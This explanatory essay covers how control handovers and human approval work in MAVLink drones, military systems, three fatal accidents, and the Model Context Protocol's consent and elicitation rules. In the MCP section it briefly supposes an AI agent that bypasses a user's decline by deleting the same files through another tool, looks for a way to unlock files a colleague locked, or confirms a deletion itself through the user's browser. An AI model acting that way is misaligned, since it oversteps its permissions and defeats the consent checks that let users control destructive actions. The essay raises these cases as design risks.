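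MAVLink is an open protocol common on small drones. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) describes its header, which identifies the sending system and the component within it. MAVLink's older control request adds a passkey of up to 25 characters. The vehicle can accept the request, or reject it because the passkey is wrong or another station already has control. One version of the request sends the passkey as plain text, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy it.

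### A handover, message by message

MAVLink's developers have since designed a fuller procedure, which first appeared in the protocol's development message set. For example, a ship might be controlling a drone that is searching for a missing boat, and a shore station might need to take over because the ship is about to leave.

1. The drone regularly broadcasts a control status message. It names the ship's station as the controller and shows that another station needs permission to take over.
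2. The shore station sends a request for control.
3. The drone replies "failed" to the shore station, because the ship has not given permission. It also forwards the request to the ship.
4. The ship's station replies "accepted". At this point it has accepted only the notice, and the ship still has control.
5. If the ship's operator agrees, the ship's station either releases control or sends a message that permits a takeover.
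6. The shore station sends its request again. In the case of a permitted takeover it has ten seconds to do so, after which the ship's station is supposed to withdraw the permission.
7. The drone replies "accepted" to the shore station and changes its control status message to name the new controller. The other components on board read that message and begin to take commands from the shore.

In this exchange, "accepted" means in step 4 that a machine has received the request, and in step 7 that control has been granted. A programmer who mistook the first meaning for the second could build a display that showed the shore operator "ship has agreed" while the ship's operator was still reading the request. Air traffic messages avoid this confusion by using different words for a logical acknowledgement and a WILCO.

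The effect of a lost link depends on when it happens. If the ship loses contact with the drone between steps 3 and 5, the shore station doesn't get control, even if its own link works perfectly, because the procedure treats a request as refused if it isn't answered within a time limit. This default prevents an unauthorized station from taking control just because nobody responds, but it also prevents the shore station from taking over if the ship has sunk.

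The ship's station is responsible for withdrawing the takeover permission after ten seconds. If the ship loses contact with the drone just after granting permission, the station cannot withdraw it. The permission could then stay open longer than the ship's operator intended, unless the drone's maker has added an onboard timer.

A loss of contact at step 7 matters less. The shore station may miss the reply "accepted", but the drone repeats its control status message, so the station can confirm that it has control when the link returns. Until then, the shore station has control but does not show this to its operator, and the ship's operator may already have turned to something else. MAVLink's description advises the pilots at both stations to coordinate a safe handover outside the protocol, and a radio call would be enough here.

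JAUS handles a silent controller differently. It can require the controlling component to renew its control within a set time, and control lapses if the component doesn't. In the search for the boat, the shore station could take over from the sunken ship without permission. The same rule would let the station take over during a brief radio fault, even if the ship's operator was still at work and had refused the request. For a search drone over open sea, most operators would probably still prefer that control lapse.

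If neither station can reach the drone, its autopilot follows a setting that the owner chose earlier. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the choices include holding position, returning, landing and continuing the mission.

### The station and the person in it

All three vehicle standards can identify which station has control, but they do much less to establish that a person at that station is making decisions. MAVLink stations regularly send a short heartbeat message, and a drone can treat a missing heartbeat as a lost link. Software sends the heartbeat, so it continues even if the operator falls asleep or leaves the room.

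MAVLink 2.0's optional 13-byte signature does not show whether a person or a program sent a command. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* describes the signature as protection against tampering. It includes a timestamp, and a timestamp that is off by more than a minute is treated as a sign of trouble. A valid signature is good evidence that the sender holds the right key, but the key is normally stored in the station, where a program can use it as easily as a person can.

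Checks on the order and content of messages have a similar limit. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) presents DATUM, a tool that lets engineers specify the order in which messages may be sent and the values they may contain. MAVLink has more than 300 message types, so DATUM generates their definitions automatically, in about 8,500 lines of code. During flight, it checks on the drone that messages follow the engineers' protocol.

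Such a check could be useful in the handover. For example, engineers could write a rule that the drone must reject a new route from the shore station until the ship has given permission. The rule would catch a faulty or hostile station that skipped a step, but not a program on the ship that gave permission automatically, because that program would send the right message at the right time.

Air traffic controllers and pilots resolve uncertain cases by talking to each other. Under the FAA order, a controller must use voice to replace an instruction that is still open, and may cancel the old message only after the pilot has acknowledged the new instruction by voice. If the data link shuts down, controllers must also resolve every open instruction with each aircraft by voice. This is slow, but it works because each aircraft has a crew and each controller handles a limited number of aircraft,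 whereas one operator with twenty drones has nobody on board to call.

A vehicle standard could require stronger evidence that a person made the decision, such as a named operator in each approval and a personal key that the operator unlocks for that decision. Investigators would then know whose key approved an action, and an unattended station could not approve one. However, every approval would take longer, and a tired operator could still unlock the key without reading the request.

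### Interchangeable software for combat aircraft

The distinction between a station and a person matters more when the station can be another aircraft. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. It requires them to follow its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which separates the mission software from the aircraft's flight systems so the Air Force can switch to another company's mission software without replacing the aircraft.

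By early 2026, the Air Force had put Collins Aerospace's mission software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on Anduril's YFQ-44A. This is good evidence that the interfaces work, but it doesn't show that the two companies' software would make the same choice in the same situation. The Air Force may not want it to, since it hopes companies will compete to write better software.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues that autonomous military systems need standards for behaviour as well as for interfaces. For example, a pilot might approve an uncrewed jet's attack on one vehicle, and the jet might then lose contact with the pilot and find that the vehicle has moved next to two others. One company's software might turn the jet back, while another's might search for the original vehicle and continue the attack. Both could have received the same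 approval in the same format, so the pilot would need to know which software was on board to know what the approval had allowed.

One objection is that behaviour is much harder to specify and test than a message, because engineers can list the valid replies to a request but not every arrangement of vehicles on a road. A detailed standard might also fix today's tactics in place and remove much of the reason for having competing software.

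These are good reasons to keep behavioural standards narrow, but weaker reasons to have none. Interface standards already contain some rules of behaviour. JAUS specifies what happens when a controller fails to renew its control, and MAVLink's handover treats no reply as a refusal. A similar rule for combat aircraft could make an approval expire when the link fails, or limit it to the target the pilot saw. Companies could still compete on how well their software flies, searches and avoids threats, and a pilot who switched between companies' aircraft would know what "approved" meant on each.

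## What happened when a link kept a fact from the person deciding?

A pilot who knows exactly what "approved" means can still approve the wrong thing if an important fact never arrives. This seems to have happened in three accidents that investigators have studied: a US warship shot down an airliner in 1988, two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002, and US missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In each case, better information existed nearby, sometimes in the same room as the person who needed it.

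### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the Airbus with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

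Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with weapons control, and shared its tracks with other ships over a data link called Link 11. A track is a system's running record of one detected object, and each track has a four-digit number so that ships sharing it have a common name for it. Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, explains that each ship had its own block of numbers. Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and the frigate USS Sides had 3400 to 3576, but Sides used a number from outside its block for the airliner.

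The inquiry's timeline, in Greenwich time, includes these events:

- 06:47: Vincennes's radar detects the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and the ship reports it on the link as track 4474.
- 06:48: Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matches the two tracks, keeps 4131 and sends a message dropping 4474.
- 06:50: An operator on Vincennes reports a military identification code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters.
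- 06:51: HMS Manchester, a British ship, reports a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as track 4474.
- 06:52: An operator at a fire-control console on Vincennes calls up 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number is 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.
- 06:53:45 (approximately): With the airliner 15 miles away, Captain Will Rogers begins to hear that it is descending. The tapes show it climbing.
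- 06:54:05: Rogers turns the firing key.
- 06:54:43: The first missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet.

The F-14 report came from a mistake with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship or battery sends a coded query and an aircraft's transponder answers. Only military aircraft use Mode II replies, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent only Mode III. But the operator's console accepted replies from a limited area that did not move with the track the operator had selected. The area stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so a Mode II reply from a military aircraft on the ground could look like the airliner's. The ship's main system never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner.

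Dotterway proposes a second mix-up, relying largely on interviews with Rogers. Aegis had changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 without alerting the operators. When the aircraft was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and somebody typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the aircraft's symbol on the screen. By then the destroyer USS Spruance had given 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and Manchester had passed the track on. The operator got correct information about the A-6, which was flying fast and descending. Aegis also kept an internal number for each object, and the airliner's never changed, but operators could not see it.

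The tapes support part of this account. Somebody did call up the A-6's data, and two of the crew later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots. The airliner was flying at about 385 knots, so those figures fit the A-6 much better.

The timing fits less well. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator called it up, so the drop came by about 06:53:45. The inquiry found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about then. The A-6's data could have started the idea that the aircraft was diving, but they could hardly have supplied the false altitudes that followed. Several crew members remembered 7,800 feet, which doesn't match the A-6's recorded altitude either. The inquiry traced one of those memories to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

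The inquiry blamed stress and expectation instead. It ruled out a "track crossover" on the finding that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that finding doesn't address the reuse of 4474. With advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, it concluded that one operator had probably fitted the data to the F-14 he expected, an effect it called "scenario fulfillment". The operator called out falling altitudes while his own console showed rising ones. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed them on without checking the display in front of him. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

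*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) compares the two explanations. Rogers quoted the Navy's medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more people had misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists who later testified to Congress nevertheless favoured stress. Roberts concludes that nobody may ever know for certain. *H-020-1* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, presents the number mix-up as fact, though the evidence doesn't establish it. Dotterway calls the mix-up "one small piece of a complex puzzle", which seems fair because the F-14 label came first and did not depend on a track number.

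Senior officers also disagreed about how much the supposed dive mattered. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, thought the last warning of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the warning was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any radio calls. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, and the inquiry recommended that the Navy consider adding it.

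The captain of Sides, David Carlson, had meanwhile decided that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson didn't tell Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave it a better picture than he had. Vincennes received the track number from Sides within about a minute, but never Carlson's opinion of what the track was.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review explains, show the results to the operators as icons. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt.

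The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The object now met every criterion for a hostile missile, so they fired.

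FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment. The equipment had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally, so they had no sign that their replies had stopped. The missile battery's crew could not distinguish an aircraft with a broken transponder from a missile without one.

The classification rules made this worse by counting the missing reply as evidence of a missile. According to a copy of the ministry's summary in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the Patriot computer's criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, as well as a Tornado descending to land. The British board of inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on the known threat.

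The battery was also in autonomous mode, the reports' term for working alone, because of a problem with its communications equipment. This is different from Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. People launched the missile that hit the Tornado, but their battery lacked a proper link to units that might have known a friendly aircraft was coming in to land.

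Accounts of how much time the crew had differ because they cover different intervals. FlightGlobal, citing US Central Command, says the newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide while monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. Three minutes might have been enough for the crew to phone another unit, if they had had a line and a reason to doubt the symbol.

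Their training gave them few reasons to doubt it. Patriot control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The British board found several causes. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that a battery misidentified the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the battery's isolation as one of eight contributory factors. Others include the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, IFF procedures and the routes given to returning aircraft.

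The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked at the whole Patriot force. SpaceNews reports that the board found the military had given the systems too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The board also criticised the IFF equipment and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that the IFF deficiency had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

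More human involvement alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot operators were already involved, and they saw a missile symbol and no reply. To overrule the computer, they would have needed other evidence and the training to look for it.

### The collision over Überlingen

Just before midnight on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying mostly schoolchildren were crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zürich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

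Each aircraft had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other traffic. A TCAS unit queries nearby transponders about once a second and estimates when each aircraft will come closest. If a collision seems likely, it tells its own crew to climb or descend, an instruction called a resolution advisory.

The two units must not select the same direction, so when one selects "climb" or "descend", it sends the other a coordination message limiting it to the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address changes its selection. The units do this without involving the pilots or the controller.

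Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, set out the sequence in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The times are again Greenwich time:

- 21:34:42: TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- 21:34:49: The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- 21:34:56: TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
- 21:35:03: The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev.
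- 21:35:19: The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller.
- 21:35:24: TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.
- 21:35:32: The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

The two TCAS units successfully coordinated opposite directions. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended more than 1,100 feet and collided. In the cockpit recording in the BFU appendices, one member of the Tupolev's crew points out that "it says 'climb'", and another answers that the controller "is guiding us down".

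The coordination message sent to the Boeing's unit included the manoeuvre the Tupolev's unit had selected, but not whether the Tupolev's pilots were flying it. TCAS could still track the Tupolev's altitude, but its software did not reverse the advisories in time. A later version, 7.1, is better at reversing them when one aircraft does not comply.

The controller had no automatic display of the advisories, so he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's crew did so only 13 seconds before the collision. Flight International reports that about 30 seconds before the collision, he had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was at about ten o'clock.

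The Zürich controller was working alone. Maintenance had reduced his automatic collision warnings and taken the main telephone system out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to call him but could not get through. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the BFU's criticism of its training and safety management.

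According to the same article, the BFU was concerned that international rules on TCAS were ambiguous enough for regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. The BFU argued that the only workable procedure was for a crew to follow the advisory immediately and then tell the controller, because discussing it first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made explicit that pilots must follow the advisory even when it contradicts the controller, and that a controller who hears of an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

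The rule works only if the controller knows about the advisory, and this is the main argument for sending it to the controller's screen automatically. Crews are busy during an advisory and may report it late or unclearly. A controller posting on a pilots' forum as Don't Look Now (2004) welcomed the BFU's proposals as an extra safeguard, and noted that the altitudes on the Zürich controller's radar were several seconds out of date.

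There are reasonable objections to reporting TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. The report would take a few seconds to reach the screen, and it would show what TCAS had ordered, which the crew might not be doing. Regulators would have to decide whether the controller must stop giving instructions when the advisory appears or only when the crew confirms it. If the controller stops at once and the crew ignores TCAS, neither the controller nor TCAS is separating the aircraft. Automatic reports still seem worth having, mainly because they could stop a controller from repeating a conflicting instruction.

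### Would a different message have changed the outcome?

Überlingen is the best candidate, although the margin was small. Seven seconds before the advisories, the controller first told the Tupolev's crew to descend, so an automatic report of the advisories could not have prevented that instruction. He repeated it seven seconds after the advisories. If the report had reached his screen and he had noticed it within those seven seconds, he might have stayed silent or withdrawn the instruction, and the crew would have had 29 seconds left to climb.

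The Tupolev's crew already had the correct instruction in the cockpit, so a clear rule could have achieved more than a new message. With a second controller or a working telephone, Zürich air traffic control might have separated the aircraft before TCAS had to intervene. Rules and staffing were therefore larger causes than the missing message.

On Vincennes, an alert about the changed track number would have been easy to add and might have prevented one false report, but it would not have removed the F-14 label. Crowe thought that even without that label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as a possible threat and probably acted the same way.

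A better message to the airliner might have helped more. The inquiry found the ship's radio warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. It also thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency, since he was busy talking to air traffic control. Vincennes was reading the airliner's transponder code, 6760, which the pilot had set himself. A call to "the aircraft using code 6760" on his air traffic frequency would have been much more likely to get an answer, but US ships had too few suitable radios to monitor those frequencies properly.

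Some causes had nothing to do with messages. Cox writes that Vincennes had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, contrary to standing orders, after one of them fired near its helicopter. That put Rogers in a gun battle under an airline route, with about four minutes to deal with an unknown aircraft.

No new type of IFF reply would have helped the Tornado if its equipment could not transmit. A report from another unit that a friendly aircraft was about to land might have saved the Tornado, if the battery could receive the report and its rules required the crew to wait. Tighter classification criteria would have worked even without a link. The rules and training therefore look like the larger cause here too, although the missing link removed the battery crew's best chance of noticing the mistake.

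These three cases are well known because they ended in deaths, so they cannot show how often such links work. The Fogarty inquiry put commercial traffic over the Persian Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week, and nearly all of it passed American warships safely. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 war were friendly fire. That matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports the other nine, which were Iraqi missiles. The percentage leaves out every friendly aircraft that a battery tracked and did not fire at. The U.S. Army (2004) counted 54 American and coalition batteries in the war, so there were probably a great many such aircraft.

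To find out how dangerous a reused track number is, investigators would need to know how often ships reused numbers, how often an operator then called up the wrong aircraft, and how often somebody noticed in time. They would need similar counts for conflicting instructions from TCAS and controllers, most of which end with the aircraft passing each other safely. Investigators could get some of these counts from recordings, but they normally examine only the recordings from the day of the accident.

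## When does the Model Context Protocol bring in a person?

The crews in those accidents had minutes or seconds to decide. Someone whose AI agent is about to delete their files could usually take hours, but only if the software stops to ask. Whether it stops depends partly on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The revision dated 28 July 2026 still appears to be current. When releasing that revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries.

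An MCP client is an AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers clients data and tools, which are functions the server can run, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. (Strictly, the application is the "host" and the client is a connector inside it, but the specification often uses "client" for both.) The AI model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server runs the tool. The user normally deals only with the client.

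### Deleting files, step by step

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to clear old files out of a shared folder, and the assistant is connected to a server with a tool called "delete_files".

1. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and inputs, and perhaps some hints about its behaviour. The client can show the user this list.
2. The client passes the list to the model, which chooses "delete_files" and fills in 214 file names.
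3. The client can show the user the tool and the file names and ask whether to go ahead.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server can delete the files at once. It can also return a result of the type "input_required", with a question such as "Delete 214 files permanently?" This question is an elicitation.
6. The client puts the question to the user, then sends the whole call again with the answer attached.
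7. The server deletes the files and returns a result of the type "complete". The client gives it to the model and can show it to the user.

The user could object at steps 1, 3 and 6, and could check the outcome at step 7. Whoever connects the server can object before any of these steps, but in a company that may not be the user. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a setup in which an administrator authorizes a connection once and the users inherit it. A server can also add tools after it is connected, and the protocol recommends, but does not require, showing the user the new list.

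In earlier revisions of the protocol, the server sent its question over a connection that stayed open while the user decided. Supabase, a database company, ran its server without such connections, so it couldn't easily ask users anything. Now that the order of the messages has changed, it plans to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data, which will probably give some of them a say they didn't have before.

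The new procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) ends the first call at step 5, and the server must not assume that the client will ever send the second. A server that asks the user before deleting files therefore keeps them if the user never answers. MAVLink's drones also treat silence as a refusal, but MCP sets no time limit, so an answer could arrive a week later.

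The server can attach a block of data to its question, and the client must return that data unchanged. Server developers SHOULD include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in it. Without the fingerprint, a faulty or hostile client could attach the user's approval to delete 214 old files to a call that deletes the whole folder. Even with all three, a client could send the same approved call twice unless the developer prevents it. Repeating a call that deletes specific named files does little harm, but repeating one that deletes "the ten oldest files" would delete twenty.

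### Advice for tools, rules for questions

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them automatically. Step 3 depends on a recommendation that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" a call. Clients SHOULD also ask for confirmation, show when a tool runs, and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. But the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A client could delete all 214 files without asking the user and still comply, if its maker had a good reason to leave out the prompt.

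The advice is also imprecise about which calls need user confirmation. One passage recommends it for "operations" and another for "sensitive operations", and the client's maker decides which operations are sensitive.

In the draft overview of the July revision on the Model Context Protocol's official site, words such as "must" are binding only in capitals. The sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" has the word in lower case, so under the overview's own rules it is not binding. A reader who skipped the paragraph about capitals could easily conclude that consent is compulsory. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

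The rules for elicitation are firmer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, a client MUST make clear which server is sending the request, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review and change a form before sending it. Leaving out the decline button therefore breaks the standard, while leaving out the prompt at step 3 may not.

These rules apply only when a server sends a question, or elicitation, to a client. Clients don't have to support elicitation, and a server must not send one to a client that hasn't declared support. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to return an error naming the missing feature if it can't process a call without it. A careful maker can therefore build a server that refuses to delete anything through a client that has no way to ask the user. A less careful maker, whose tool probably needs the question most, can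 skip it.

The difference is understandable. An elicitation lets an outside company ask the user a question, so the user needs to know who is asking. A MUST at step 3 would apply to every tool, including one that looks up the weather, and would rule out agents that work overnight with nobody at the screen. Confirmation could be compulsory only for destructive tools, but the client usually has only the server's description to tell it which tools those are.

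An "accept" answer, like a pilot's WILCO, doesn't show whether a person or a program chose it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby library handles "input_required" results automatically once the client's developer has registered a handler, a piece of code that supplies the answer. The handler can show the user a form or return "accept" by itself. If the client is working for another agent, through a standard such as Agent2Agent, the question may have to pass through that agent before it reaches a person.

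### Accept, decline and cancel

A user can answer an elicitation in three ways. "Accept" means they approved and submitted the form, and "decline" means they explicitly refused. "Cancel" covers cases where they did neither, such as when they closed the window or pressed Escape, or when the page failed to load.

Separate messages for declining a request and cancelling it, such as by closing the window, let the server's developer handle the two cases differently. After a decline, the server might offer to move the files to a recycle bin instead. After a cancel, it might ask again later. If both produced the same message, the server would either keep asking people who had said no or stop asking people who had pressed the wrong key.

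Servers MUST handle a decline, but they MAY return the same question on every attempt until they have what they need. The Ruby library stops after eight rounds when it puts such questions to clients on older protocol revisions, so a user could still be asked eight times whether to delete their files.

A decline also answers only the server's question. The user's request to clear out the folder still stands, and the model may have other tools. If one of them runs commands on the computer, the model could try to delete the same files that way, and only the client could detect this.

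The server can influence the answer through the form. A form can have text, numbers, yes-or-no questions and choices from a list, and the server can suggest a value for each. Clients that support these suggestions SHOULD pre-fill the form with them. The file server could list all 214 files with every box ticked, and a hurried user who pressed "submit" would then delete them all, rather than none as they would if the boxes started empty. A suggested value is a weaker default than a gate that locks after thirty seconds, because somebody still has to press the button.

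Forms cannot contain nested structures, a limit meant to keep clients simple. So the user would see a flat list of files instead of a folder tree, and might not notice that 40 of them belong to one unfinished project.

### Secrets on a separate web page

Anything a user types into a form passes through the client. Servers therefore must not use forms to request passwords, access keys or payment details, and must send the user to a web page instead. The client must show the full address and get the user's explicit consent before opening it. It must also open the page so that neither the client nor the model has access to what the user types.

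In this mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. They may still close it without logging in or paying. When the client sends the call again, the server determines whether the user finished, and if they haven't, it can return another "input_required".

MCP also does the most to establish who made a decision when the person decides on a web page. In the specification's example of an attack, Alice starts a request that needs a login and tricks Bob into opening the link. Bob logs in, and the server connects his account to Alice's session. To prevent this, the server MUST check that the person who opens the page is the person who started the request, and it cannot accept the client's claim about who that is without verifying it.

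A file server's maker could use the same method for large deletions by having the user log in to the server's own page and confirm there. That would be better evidence that the user approved than an "accept" from the client, because the client couldn't produce it alone. But it would be slow, and an agent that could operate the user's logged-in browser might still confirm the deletion itself.

### What goes to the model first

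When a tool fails, the client SHOULD give the error to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again. The specification's example is a flight search with a departure date in the past. Few users would want to hear about this error, and the model can easily fix the date.

If "delete_files" returns "permission denied" for 12 of the 214 files, a colleague may have locked them on purpose. A person might stop and ask the colleague, while a model might look for a tool that unlocks the files so it can finish the job. The protocol's text on tools recommends that clients log tool use, so the user could find out afterwards, but it doesn't recommend showing the user the error when it occurs.

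Servers can also label content for the user, for the "assistant" (the model) or for both, and give it a priority from 0 to 1. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lists filtering by audience as one use for these labels. The file server could label the message "214 files deleted" for the user and the full list of names for the model. The user wouldn't have to read a long list, but they might miss a file that shouldn't have been deleted. The labels are optional hints, so another client might show everything.

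An extension called MCP Apps lets a server display its own interactive panel inside the client. A "delete" button in that panel sends a message to the client. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), such actions take the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. If the client prompts the user for consent, a server's maker cannot use the button to bypass that prompt.

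Another feature, sampling, lets a server use the client's model. For example, the file server might request a summary of each old document before deleting it. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* recommends that a person be able to deny the request, edit the prompt and review the response. It includes a diagram of a request for the weather in two cities, in which the user gives approval four times.

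In April, Van Gent (2026) proposed deprecating sampling, and the July revision did so. Sampling and the advice on human approval that goes with it will remain in the specification for at least twelve months, but new products SHOULD NOT adopt sampling, and existing ones SHOULD switch to calling an AI company's models directly. A server that calls the models directly sends the client no request, so the user has nothing to approve or edit. The overview of the previous revision included the principle that users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", which the draft overview of the new revision omits.

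The practical loss is probably small, because a server whose maker had an account with an AI company could always call a model directly. Sampling gave users a chance to review only the requests that servers chose to send through the client.

### Four hints about a tool

A client that asks the user to approve every tool call would soon become tiresome, so its maker needs a way to pick out the risky calls. Tool annotations, in which a server describes how its own tools behave, are meant to help. The four behavioural hints date from the protocol's revision of 26 March 2025, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe them in a March 2026 post.

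| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, instead of only adding? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is calling it twice with the same input the same as calling it once? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
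| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check its output for untrusted content |

The documentation of Nuxt, a web framework, labels a sample delete tool as destructive, idempotent and closed to the outside world. The tool is idempotent because deleting something twice has the same result as deleting it once. A tool that deletes the ten oldest files is not idempotent, because a second call deletes ten more. This difference has mattered more since July because, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client whose connection breaks during a call loses that call and has to send it again as a new one.

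The defaults for missing hints are deliberately cautious, so a client has to assume that a tool with no annotations may make destructive changes and interact with external entities. Many servers omit annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A strict client would warn the user before running a tool that only tells the time if its author had left out the hints. Enough warnings like that would give the client's developer a good reason to relax the defaults, including for tools that delete files.

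A server's maker can annotate a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. Clients therefore MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* goes further, with a note that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

That note is slightly broader than it needs to be. If an unknown server marks its tool as destructive, the client can act on that hint with little risk, because the only result is an extra prompt. Hints that a tool is safe are the dangerous ones, because they remove a prompt.

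The specification leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients trust every installed server equally. With such a client, a user who installs a server in January has effectively accepted whatever hints it sends in December. The user is unlikely to have seen those hints, because in March 2026 no client displayed them in its approval prompts.

### Hints and contracts

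Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal for tool annotations. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. Under the specification's compromise, every annotation is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

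In their post, the maintainers turn this into a test for new proposals. A hint helps a client decide and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong, whereas a contract is enforced by the system. The maintainers argue that an annotation that is valuable only when it is true is really a contract, and belongs in access controls or in the software that runs the tool. For instance, to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a company should block the tool's network access or run it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer.

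The existing read-only hint doesn't clearly pass this test. It mainly lets a client skip the confirmation, which is safe only if the hint is true. The maintainers accept this for untrusted servers, whose hints they think clients shouldn't act on. But trusted servers have bugs too. An author might mark a tool "read-only" and a year later add an option that deletes duplicate files. The client would still skip the confirmation, and the user would learn of the change only after a file was missing.

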